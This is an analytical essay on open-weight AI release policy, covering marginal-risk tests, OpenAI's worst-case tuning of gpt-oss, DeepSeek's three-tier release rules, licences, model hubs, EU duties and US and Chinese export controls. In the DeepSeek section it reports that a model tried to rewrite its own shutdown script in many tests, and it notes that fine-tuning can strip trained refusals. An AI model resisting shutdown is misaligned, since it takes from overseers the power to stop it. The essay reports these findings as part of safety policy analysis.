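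Black and colleagues also opposed reserving language models for companies and governments, which they thought far more likely than a random individual to do large-scale harm. They were probably right about a random individual, but a public release reaches a very large number of people, and its risk comes mostly from the few who are most skilled and most determined to do harm.

### Six steps and a government's answer

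*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives a six-step procedure for making the comparison. (A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many tasks.) The table applies the steps to an illustrative case in which criminals use an open model to write emails with false invoices.

| Step | What an analyst must establish | False invoices |
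|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would misuse the model, and how | Criminals send office workers personalised emails that ask for payment |
| 2. Existing risk | How much of this happens without open models | Criminals already write such emails by hand or with closed chatbots |
| 3. Existing defences | What stops it now | Spam filters, and firms that require a second person to approve payments |
| 4. Marginal risk | What open models add despite those defences | Whether more firms pay false invoices |
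| 5. Ease of defence | How easily people could counter the added risk | Staff could phone the supplier before paying |
| 6. Uncertainty | What the conclusion takes for granted | Spam filters can cope with more varied emails |

The fourth step is difficult because it is much easier to show that a model writes a convincing email than to show that a firm lost money it would otherwise have kept. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their six steps and found that most had skipped some. They concluded that the existing research was not enough to establish how much risk open models added.

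They also worked through two cases themselves. For automated searches for software flaws, they judged the added risk low, partly because defenders could use the same tools. They were more concerned about fake sexual images of real people, which open image models had made easier to produce and which existing defences did little to stop.

Their judgment about hacking was reasonable in early 2024, but open models can now carry out long attacks on simulated networks. The six steps still apply, but someone has to repeat them for each generation of models.

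One objection is that the fourth step requires evidence that often appears only after a release, when it is too late to reverse it. Closed models can partly solve this problem, because they usually reach a given level of ability months before open ones. Their providers can see in their logs how people try to misuse an ability, and could publish what they find before the ability appears in downloadable weights. The delay that Anthropic gained for defenders could also be used to collect evidence.

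The US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) used marginal risk to advise the government in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). It asked what risks and benefits open weights added beyond those of closed models and other technologies. This was meant to keep the government from treating open models more strictly than equally risky alternatives. NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights at that time or to rule out restrictions in the future. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it and be ready to act if the risks grew.

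NTIA also cautioned that the existence of unsafe systems did not make it wise to release another equally unsafe one. This is somewhat inconsistent with a purely marginal test, under which an equally unsafe model adds almost no risk. The caution makes sense if the government also cares about total risk, or doesn't want developers to justify their releases by pointing to one another's.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

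Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and tested the resulting models (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They reasoned that testing only the released model would understate the risk, because anyone with the weights could train it further.

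OpenAI compared strengthened versions of its open-weight model gpt-oss with its closed model o3 and with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The strengthened versions did worse than o3, which OpenAI had placed below "High", the level of ability at which its policy requires stronger safeguards. In biology, gpt-oss seemed to go slightly beyond what existing open models could do, but on most tests at least one of those models came close to the strengthened version. OpenAI cited these results as part of its reason for publishing the weights.

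The comparison with o3 was an absolute test. gpt-oss stayed below OpenAI's limit on danger, and would have done so even if no other open model had existed. The comparison with DeepSeek and the others measured marginal risk. A model could pass either test and fail the other. If every public model were already at the "High" level, another at that level would add little risk but would still exceed OpenAI's limit.

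The study's comparison was harsh on gpt-oss in one way, because OpenAI had deliberately strengthened gpt-oss but not its rivals. Equal effort to strengthen DeepSeek's model would probably have reduced the difference. But OpenAI could use only the methods and tools of 2025. People can still download gpt-oss and combine it with better tools, so its worst case may be worse today than the study found. OpenAI also had an interest in the result because it wanted to release the model, although three outside groups of experts reviewed its method.

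### DeepSeek's three tiers

In December 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* criticized DeepSeek for apparently releasing its V3.2 model without testing it for safety. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of a policy on when it will release weights. The document was gone from the company's website by the next day, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a Chinese news report based on copies saved by users. It is therefore unclear whether the policy is in force.

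DeepSeek says in the document that it will keep publishing weights, and argues that openness speeds up research, lets outsiders check how models behave and reduces dependence on any one provider. It then compares each new model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading closed models. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) gives the fullest account of the resulting tiers.

| Tier | The model's level in a risk area | Conditions for publishing its weights |
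|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Routine evaluation |
| L2 | Equal to or above that model, but below the closed frontier | Analysis against "red lines"; protective measures, preferably ones that still work after release; tests without external filters; consideration of a staged release; approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the closed frontier | Analysis showing a documented safety margin below the red lines; approval by the ethics committee |

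DeepSeek assigns a tier separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model, as 赵 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*. An overall ranking could hide a danger in one area. Suppose a new model beats every closed model at cyberattacks but trails the best open models in the other three areas. Its average might look unremarkable, but it would be L3 for cyberattacks and L1 for the rest. Since DeepSeek can't publish the weights for only some uses, the L3 conditions would apply to the whole release.

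In each area, the evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available protections reduce the risk enough. The answer to the last question depends on how people will get the model. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek evaluates its hosted service and its downloadable weights separately. Each needs its own approval, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), so a model may be safe enough to sell through the API but too dangerous to publish.

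Before publishing weights, DeepSeek has to test the model without the filters that run on its own servers, because those filters don't come with the download. ChinaTechNews reports that in a recent evaluation by Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters and in 12% with them.

These tests are still milder than OpenAI's because they leave in place any refusals trained into the weights, even though users can remove those refusals. Press accounts of the policy describe no test in which DeepSeek deliberately makes a model more capable of harmful tasks.

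DeepSeek may also have trouble comparing its models with the best closed models. OpenAI and Anthropic don't serve Chinese companies, so DeepSeek may have to rely on published scores. These can be missing for the abilities that matter most, since a closed provider has little reason to publish detailed results on biological weapons.

DeepSeek's L3 conditions probably affect few models for now. In AISI's July tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro was weaker at hacking than the open-weight GLM-5.2, so a new model with V4 Pro's ability would have been only L1 in that area. The L3 conditions are meant for when DeepSeek's models catch up.

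Other Chinese developers have begun to consider the same problem. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), from Concordia AI and Z.ai, published a *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* in November. Alibaba and Tencent recently announced that they would reduce the hacking ability of their advanced models to make open releases safer, according to 观察者网. Removing an ability from the weights would let a developer publish an otherwise strong model, but it would also deny that ability to defenders who want to run the model on their own networks.

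### Ten small increases

A test of marginal risk can approve every release in a series that is dangerous as a whole, because each developer can truthfully show that its own contribution was small. If each release is allowed to add 10% to the existing risk, ten releases can raise it to about 2.6 times its original level (1.1^10).

Measurement error makes gradual increases in capability easier to miss. Epoch AI's margin of error for Kimi K2.6 was about 11 points wide, so a successor that was two points better might show no clear improvement. If developers treat "no clear improvement" as "no added risk", capability could increase substantially over several releases without any one of them appearing to add risk.

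The calculation assumes, though, that each release is more capable than the last. Ten equally capable models would add little more risk than the first, because a criminal needs only one of them. Risk can also fall between releases as programmers fix flaws and companies improve their defences. The figure of 2.6 is therefore not a forecast, but the problem is real when successive models keep improving, as open-weight models largely have since 2022.

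One answer is to keep the baseline fixed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' safety policies, quotes a test OpenAI uses to decide which dangers to track. Under this test, a harm is "net new" if people could not have caused it in the same way with existing tools, for instance those of 2021, and without advanced AI. Measured against 2021, the risk from the tenth release in the example would be 2.6 times the baseline, rather than 10% above it.

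After some years, a fixed baseline counts against a new model everything that free models already do. A developer deciding whether withholding its model would help needs to know the marginal risk, which is the risk that this one release would add. But only a fixed baseline can show how much the total risk has grown, including when a series of releases that each looked harmless has added too much.

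The other answer is to set an absolute limit. If no release may raise the total to 1.5 times the original risk or more, the first four of the ten releases can go ahead, which brings the total to 1.46. The fifth has to wait because it would bring the total to 1.61, although it adds the same 10% as the others. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) calls such limits red lines, at which the risk becomes too high for a developer to continue, and suggests that developers could set separate ones for publishing weights.

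DeepSeek's red lines look like limits of this kind. They are based on a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has five red lines across the four risk areas. These lines take into account where people use the model, who might misuse it and which abilities would help them. The laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which applied an earlier version of the framework, also used "yellow lines" as early warnings. None of the models tested crossed the yellow line for hacking. DeepSeek's evaluators must record a release's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one, according to 程, so the company has evidently considered the objection.

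But the limit has a gap, because L1 models need no red-line analysis. Suppose a rival publishes weights that cross a red line for hacking. A slightly weaker DeepSeek model would then be L1, and DeepSeek could publish it after routine evaluation, although the same model would have been L2 or L3 before the rival's release. The policy does forbid any release whose remaining risk DeepSeek judges unacceptable, which might stop such a model. Requiring the red-line analysis for every model near a red line, whatever its tier, would be a more reliable safeguard.

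Outsiders also cannot easily tell how strict the limit is. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgment instead of numerical thresholds and makes no commitment to publish its full analysis of safety margins. The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, so the people who approve a release include some of those who built the model and will have to sell it. The committee can invite outside experts when necessary (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*).

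### When a rival goes first

Closed providers have also written marginal risk into their safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

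Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024 had a similar clause. If a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because doing so would add little to the overall risk. It would then acknowledge that risk and press the US government to regulate. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the company's adoption of some measures likewise depended on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

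Such clauses make sense for safeguards like the classifier Anthropic added to Fable 5 after the suspension. The classifier inconveniences honest customers but hardly hinders attackers who can use an open model.

The danger is that each company lowers its safeguards in response to the last. If one developer publishes a model with weak safeguards, a second may relax its own to slightly above that level, and a third may then cite both to justify relaxing its own. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer slows this process but doesn't set a minimum, since the other developer's safeguards may be close to nothing, especially if its weights are public. The requirement that overall risk not rise meaningfully provides more protection, if OpenAI applies it to the combined effect of several adjustments rather than to each one separately.

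DeepSeek's tiers have a similar effect without a special clause. Whenever another company publishes a stronger open model, the ceiling for L1 rises automatically, without the announcement that OpenAI would have to make. Models that would have needed the committee's approval then no longer need it.

### Three positions on release

People who favour openness by default think anyone who wants to restrict a release should have to show that the release adds serious risk. NTIA's conclusion had this effect in practice, because it left developers free to publish while the government looked for evidence. The case for openness rests on benefits that are already visible, such as cheaper services, independent research and software that no foreign government can switch off. Supporters can add that vague fears about new models are easy to voice, and that the companies voicing them often sell closed models.

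Those who favour controlled access by default want the developer to show that publishing is safe. They point out that a company cannot take back a dangerous model once it has published it, but can still publish a safe one it withheld at first. Structured access through an API lets people use the model while the developer learns how they misuse it.

A simple calculation shows where the two sides disagree. Let p be the chance that a release would do serious harm, L the size of that added harm, and d the chance that waiting t months would reveal the danger in time. If B is the benefit lost in each month of delay, waiting is worthwhile when

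p × d × L > B × t.

With invented values of 2% for p, 50% for d, 1,000 for L and 4 for B, the left side is 10, so a delay of up to two and a half months is worthwhile. If an equally good model is already public, L might fall to 100 and B to 1, so the developer should wait no more than a month. Supporters of controlled access believe that L could be enormous, perhaps as large as the harm from a pandemic, while supporters of openness think that p is tiny and that their opponents underestimate B. Some of B is also hard to recover, because researchers who drop a planned project, or a small company that commits to a closed provider, may not come back when the weights are released.

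Tiered release makes the burden of proof depend on the model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for this approach, with demonstrated safety rather than ideology or commercial pressure determining how open each release is. A model much less capable than the best publicly available ones could be released with little delay, while one that would surpass them in a dangerous area would need much stronger evidence of safety. This seems the most sensible of the three, because a small chatbot and a model that can attack power stations differ too much in marginal risk for one default to suit both.

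The weakness of a tiered system is that somebody has to assign the tiers. *Beyond the Binary* found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how to release an advanced model openly, so each developer grades its own models by its own rules. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published safety policies, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba were not among them.

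Liu doubts that companies will keep to rules they wrote themselves when safety conflicts with profit. The conflict may be mild at L3, where a developer has caught up with the best closed models and can charge for access to its own. Habibi also found that developers with a large lead over open rivals are less likely to publish. The temptation to release the weights is stronger at L2, where a developer has the best open model but still trails the closed ones, because giving the weights away may be its best way to win customers from closed developers.

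## Where rules can still apply once weights are public

A release policy like DeepSeek's governs a model only until the developer publishes it. After that, the developer can still enforce a licence, model hubs can refuse to distribute the files, hosting providers can turn customers away, and governments can give orders to people and companies in their territory.

| Who acts | What they can enforce | How a user gets out of reach |
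|---|---|---|
| The developer, through its licence | Legal claims against users it can identify | Stays anonymous, or lives where a lawsuit is impractical |
| A model hub | Removal of files, closed accounts, conditions on downloading | Finds another site, a file-sharing network or an existing copy |
| A host | Filters, logs, closed accounts | Moves to a laxer host or a private machine |
| A government | Fines, purchasing rules, orders to companies | Uses a foreign supplier or a private machine |

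### Licences

EleutherAI published GPT-NeoX-20B under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model if they keep the legal notices and mark their changes. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which requires only that copies include the licence text. Neither licence restricts what people do with the model, so using R1 to commit fraud is illegal but doesn't breach its licence.

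Responsible AI Licences, or RAIL, add rules on how a model may be used. The one for BLOOM forbids, among other things, exploiting minors, spreading falsehoods to harm someone and giving medical advice. Anyone who passes on BLOOM or a modified version has to impose the same rules on the next user. Meta's Llama licences come with a policy that forbids uses such as fraud, malware and weapons development. The licences also require a company to ask Meta's permission if it had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out.

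Licence terms rest on copyright or contract, and both have gaps. Copyright protects what people create, but a training algorithm sets a model's weights, so a court may decide that nobody holds a copyright in them. A contract binds only those who agreed to it, and someone who got the files from someone else may never have agreed. Some RAIL licences, including the one for the image model Stable Diffusion, reserve the developer's right to restrict a violator's use remotely, but the developer has no way to do this on a private machine.

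Licence restrictions also get lost as people build on models. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt et al., 2025) traced licences from models on Hugging Face to applications on GitHub. In 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application, restrictive terms disappeared because the application carried a permissive licence. Some of these cases may be harmless, since an application's licence can cover its own code and leave the model's terms unchanged. But a developer who reads only the application's licence will not learn about the model's terms.

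Even a clear violation can be hard to punish. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had used a Llama model to build a military intelligence tool. Meta said its policy prohibited this, but it could not take the model back. A few days later Meta opened Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors. Until then, the ban had probably restrained law-abiding American companies more than the Chinese army.

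Licences are easiest to enforce against companies with lawyers, customers and a public address. Moonshot can easily find a host that advertises Kimi K3 on its website, so it can probably enforce the clause that requires large hosts to make a deal. Terms that protect a developer's income are therefore easier to enforce than terms that protect the public, because the people most likely to break the latter are the hardest to find.

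### Model hubs and GPT-4chan

In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, trained GPT-J further on posts from /pol/, a board notorious for racist abuse on the anonymous forum 4chan. He called the result GPT-4chan, used it to run bots that posted about 15,000 messages on the same board in a day, and then put the weights on Hugging Face.

Hugging Face at first kept the model available on the condition that its page warned about its problems, but turned off the feature that let visitors try it in a browser. After more criticism, it also blocked downloads. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company would probably have discouraged the bot experiment if Kilcher had asked.

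By the time Hugging Face blocked GPT-4chan, people had downloaded it more than 1,000 times. The documentation for text-generation-webui, a popular program for running models at home, later noted the shutdown and linked to copies elsewhere. Anyone who wanted the model could still get it within minutes. The block also came too late to affect Kilcher's bots, which ran on his own copy.

The block probably still did some good by deterring people who were curious about the model but wouldn't look for a torrent. It also kept developers from adding GPT-4chan to their software with one line of code that names a model on the hub. Nobody measured how many people gave up, though.

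A hub can also restrict access before a download. Hugging Face lets developers require users to give contact details and accept the terms before they get a model's files, but this control fails if anyone who gets the files shares them. Meta was stricter in early 2023, when it gave the first LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved. About a week later somebody posted the weights on a file-sharing network. Meta sent takedown notices to sites that helped people download them, but copies kept circulating.

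Alibaba runs a Chinese model hub called ModelScope, so an American order to Hugging Face to remove a Chinese model would leave the official files online there.

### Hosts and their customers

Most users of the largest open models can't afford the chips to run them, so they depend on a hosting company, which can apply most of the controls that OpenAI applied to GPT-3.

Suppose a criminal writes fake invoices with an open model run by a hosting company. The company has his account and payment details, and his requests run on its machines. If its usage policy forbids fraud, it can search its logs for suspicious patterns, read the requests behind them, close the account and answer a police inquiry. It can do this even if the model's licence allows everything, because the policy is part of its own contract with the customer. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that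 policymakers should recognise that such companies are often well placed to deal with misuse.

However, a host has to be willing to look for misuse. Privacy is a selling point, and some hosts keep no record of prompts and replies by default. They can still filter each request as it arrives, but they can't spot a fraud split across hundreds of harmless-looking requests. A host also loses revenue when it bans a customer, who can simply try another host. A shared list of banned customers would make that harder, but it would also spread every mistaken ban across the market.

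A customer can rent a bare machine from a cloud company and install the model there, which avoids a host's scrutiny without buying hardware. The cloud company knows who pays for the machine and can switch it off, but it doesn't normally see the prompts.

*Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) lists liability for companies that host Chinese models among the American proposals under discussion. If that liability applied to hosting itself, it could backfire, because American hosts would drop the models and their customers would move to foreign hosts or private machines, where American authorities could see less. Liability for ignoring obvious misuse would instead give hosts a reason to keep logs and act on them.

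### What a model card leaves out

Hosts and businesses need to know what a model can do to set sensible rules for it. They usually rely mainly on the model card, a document published with the weights that describes the model, its intended uses and its test results.

Many model cards are incomplete. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined 32,111 cards on Hugging Face. Card writers usually filled in the section on training, but the sections on limitations and evaluation were among those they most often left empty.

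Even a complete model card may not answer a customer's questions. A school that wants to run a homework helper on an open model might find the model's score on competition mathematics in the card. But the school also needs to know how the model responds to a pupil who writes about self-harm, and whether the developer tested that with or without the filters on its own servers. If the school downloads a compressed or modified version, the card may only repeat results for the original. And if the developer later discovers a serious fault, it has no list of users to warn.

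Better cards would help with some of this. A developer could report tests of the bare weights and list known ways to remove the refusals. It could also publish a checksum, a short code computed from the files, so that users can confirm they have the version the card describes. But a card can only inform people who want to behave responsibly, without giving the school any power over the developer or the developer any power over anyone else.

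### Duties and exemptions in the European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models, which include most large language models, when a developer makes them available in the EU. Developers' duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. For models already on the market by August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

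| Duty | Closed model | Open model | Either kind, with "systemic risk" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inform companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
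| Assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents, secure the model | No | No | Yes |

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. A common approximation for language models is

calculations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × training tokens.

Amazon Ergo uses 55 billion weights per token, so by this formula it would exceed the threshold after about 30 trillion tokens of training. A developer who stops at 25 trillion tokens gets the exemptions and one who continues to 35 trillion does not, though the two models may be about equally dangerous.

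The exemptions also require a free and open-source licence. The Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences that make large users obtain separate permission. Moonshot's terms for Kimi K3 require this of big hosts, so the model probably doesn't qualify. Meta's Llama licences have the same problem.

The Act covers developers much better than it covers people who modify their models. Under the guidelines, someone who changes a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Training a model not to refuse requests takes a tiny fraction of that. The makers of the thousands of modified models on Hugging Face therefore have almost no duties under this part of the Act, although using such a model for fraud is still a crime.

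The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order the developer to withdraw or recall a model. A recall of a closed model would work much as the American suspension of Claude Fable 5 did. The developer of an open model could take down its own page and ask hubs and hosts to do the same, but it could not recall copies on other people's machines.

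### American bans on buying, and the proposals of July 2026

In the United States, the firmest rules so far cover what governments themselves use. Texas barred DeepSeek from state employees' official devices in January 2025, and New York and Virginia followed within weeks. In its defence act for 2026, Congress ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems.

Purchasing rules are enforceable because a government knows its own employees and contractors, and a contractor that cheats can lose its contracts. The rules bind no one else, and they are harder to write for weights than for apps. For example, Perplexity, an American company, made R1 1776 by further training DeepSeek's model. A rule against sending data to DeepSeek would protect data, but it would not cover R1 1776 running on an American server. A rule against models of Chinese origin would cover it and would also guard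 against hidden biases or flaws in the weights, but agencies would have to trace the origins of every model their suppliers use.

In July 2026, soon after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Trump administration officials began to discuss broader measures, which an essay in Tech Policy Press describes as retaliation for the alleged distillation of American models. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) wrote that the government seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which Americans need a licence to export certain goods and technology. The Stack reported on ideas for making Chinese open models much harder to use in the United States, and quoted an OpenAI executive's suggestion that every agency could "issue soft law that creates FUD" (fear, uncertainty and doubt).

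Informal pressure of that kind can work on large companies. If a bank's regulator hints that Chinese models are risky, the bank's lawyers may forbid their use even if no law requires it. But the pressure would have little effect on hobbyists or criminals, and a bank would find it hard to challenge a hint in court.

### The industry letter

Nvidia organised an open letter against such restrictions, according to Masnick (2026). The letter is dated 24 July 2026, and companies kept signing into August. OpenAI and Google were missing at first but signed soon afterwards. ComplexDiscovery counted 77 names the following Tuesday, and Amazon was not yet among them. Microsoft's copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists about 270, including Amazon.

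The signatories come from every part of the market:

- **Developers:** OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral, Cohere, AI21 and EleutherAI.
- **Chip makers:** Nvidia, AMD and Intel.
- **Hubs, hosts and tools for running models:** Hugging Face, Databricks, Together AI, Fireworks AI, Featherless AI, Vercel, Ollama and Venice.
- **Security companies:** CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Corridor.
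- **Customers and investors:** Uber, Spotify, Siemens, Comcast and Andreessen Horowitz.

Anthropic did not sign. It says it opposes a ban on open-weight models, but Masnick argues that the restrictions it favours would remove most of what makes the models useful.

The letter bases its case on lower costs, more competition and customers' freedom from any single provider. It concedes that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But it argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outside researchers can find flaws in open models. A recent incident supports the point about defenders. The Stack reports that when hackers broke into Hugging Face, closed American models blocked its security team's requests for help, and the team turned to Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

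Many signatories have money at stake. Hosts sell access to open models, Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and Uber has used them to cut its bills. That doesn't make the argument wrong, and OpenAI and Google signed although they also sell closed models that compete with open ones. The letter is weakest on timing, because the signatories ask for "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms". That can work for an API provider, which can tighten its rules once a harm appears, but by then nobody can withdraw public weights.

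The essay in Tech Policy Press agrees that banning open models, foreign or domestic, is a terrible idea, but argues that their developers should still be required to reduce foreseeable risks. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes mandatory safety testing for all models, wherever they come from. This would address the danger directly, since a risky American model is no safer than an equally risky Chinese one. The proposal would still need a way to stop a foreign developer from publishing a model that fails the test.

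### What export controls and a ban could do

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers have lost control of their weights, but only at the right chokepoints. The June order against Claude Fable 5 had a good chokepoint because one company held the weights and could turn off access for everyone. The same order for Kimi K3, issued a month after its release, would have had to address everyone with a copy.

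American export law has generally not restricted published information. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with at least 10^26 calculations. The rule did not cover published weights, as WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains. The government withdrew the rule two days before it was due to take effect. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) concludes that the US government has no legal tool for controlling model weights.

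Rules can still apply to some commercial uses of public weights. In 2024 the Commerce Department used its powers over foreign technology to stop the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States. It could try to use the same powers against companies that sell access to Chinese models. An Entity List designation is weaker than its reputation suggests, because it restricts exports to the listed company. Listing Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, would cut it off from some American technology and frighten its business partners, but would not by itself forbid Americans to download the model.

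An essay in Just Security points out that controls on American developers would end open access, because developers would have to check the identity of everyone who wanted their weights, and that the controls would do little about misuse within the United States. The controls might also conflict with the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), an American appeals court held that it protects computer source code. That precedent may not extend to weights, because programmers read source code to learn from one another and nobody reads trillions of weights that way. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme regardless.

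Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask what a ban on open-weight models would actually look like and whether a government could implement it. The answer depends on what the ban forbids:

- **Selling access.** The government can find hosts easily, so this would end most commercial use within months.
- **Distributing the files.** Hugging Face and GitHub would comply, but foreign hubs and file-sharing networks would continue.
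- **Using the models in a business.** Large companies would obey. A small one could run a model on a machine in its office, and an inspector would have to search the machine to find out.
- **Possessing the files.** This is the only version that would reach private users. To enforce it, the police would have to search personal computers for files that anyone can rename or encrypt.

A ban would therefore mostly stop legitimate customers. AT&T would give up its open models, while someone who already runs a modified model to write malware would carry on. A ban on hosting would make the very largest models harder for criminals to use, since few criminals own enough chips to run them. That benefit will shrink as chips improve and developers compress models further.

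Bans would harm more than the companies affected. Brookings warns that they weaken the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation. It compares a ban on Chinese models to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it blames for higher prices.

### China's draft export rules

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, including large models and agents. The commerce ministry's notice, 商务部 (2026), invited comments until 15 November. Until the revised list takes effect, companies must register before they export any of these technologies, giving the recipient, destination, purpose and expected price.

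News reports differed on whether exporting large models would require permission. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that the draft would restrict exports of models with more than two trillion weights. The main text of the notice doesn't mention this threshold and leaves the technical details to an annex. For now, the notice requires only registration. If the report is right, the threshold would matter once the revised list is in force, because exporters of restricted technology will then need a licence.

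China's revised technology export rules do not cover technology that is already public through open release or academic papers. For future releases, a Commerce Ministry spokesperson promised automatic licences, issued almost immediately on filing (央视新闻, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026). *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026) reports that the spokesperson also explained how the rules would treat other ways of supplying a restricted model abroad.

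| What a Chinese company does with a restricted model | Treatment once the rules take effect |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an API, app or website | Outside the rules |
| Supplies a lightweight version for users' own devices | Outside the rules |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | Needs a licence |
| Installs it on its own cloud abroad | Can get an automatic licence |
| Publishes the weights | Gets an automatic licence |

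On this reading, a company would find it easier to give a model to the whole world than to install it for one foreign bank. That makes little sense as a way to contain dangerous abilities, but it fits China's industrial policy. Cheung and Wang describe open weights as a response to American chip controls. Open weights let developers around the world improve Chinese models, help Chinese chip makers adapt their products to those models and spread Chinese technology in developing countries. A manager at Z.ai told an interviewer that openness was also the only way into the American market, because "people just don't accept your API".

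The draft would prohibit exports of AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code, and restrict exports of technology that helps find software flaws. Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, writes that the ban would also cover any model trained on "core" state data, whatever its size. Companies may not export prohibited technology at all, so the automatic licences presumably cover only restricted technology. It could be hard to decide whether the ban applies to a general model that is good at writing malware, as most of the strongest models are.

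The rules do not seem to have stopped any open releases so far. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases by 23 October, according to Yuyuan Tantian. On 4 November Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has three trillion weights, well above the reported threshold.

But registration tells the government about a release before it happens, and an office that grants licences automatically can later start to examine applications. Cheung and Wang report that Chinese scholars have proposed stricter versions. Chen Bing of Nankai University would let developers release basic models after a filing, require a security assessment for frontier models and keep the most sensitive ones closed in principle. Huang Li would ban publishing any weights that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) thinks the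 Chinese government could certainly stop its companies from publishing weights but has not settled how to balance openness against control. He thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests is more likely to trigger a crackdown than fear that dissidents will use the models.

### Acting before release, and acting alone

A rule that applies before release has to reach only the developer, rather than everyone with a copy of the weights. Suppose all 1,000 people who downloaded GPT-4chan had been ordered to delete it, and each independently had a 99% chance of obeying. The chance that no copy survived would be 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. One surviving copy would be enough for the model to spread again, because its owner could share it.

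Officials who must decide before release, however, have only test results to go on, and these can miss both dangers and benefits. If they are blamed for approving bad releases but not for blocking good ones, they will tend to block too many.

Rules before release also apply only where a government has power over the developer. Raschka's figures for December 2026 allow a rough estimate of how much one country could delay open models by acting alone. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot, trailed the closed frontier by 93 days, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, trailed it by 177 days. If only the United States had stopped its developers from publishing, the lag would have stayed at 93 days. If only China had done so, the lag would have risen to at most 177 days, or less if a third country had a better open model than Amazon's.

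An essay in Just Security argues that shutting down American open models would probably not slow Chinese progress and would push governments, universities and startups around the world towards Chinese models.

China has more power over the supply of open models but less reason to use that power while they help its economy. That could change as models improve. Mark Witzke, who studies technology policy at the University of California San Diego, told Shen (2026) that China might come to share the American view that models like Mythos are too dangerous to release, "especially in open form".

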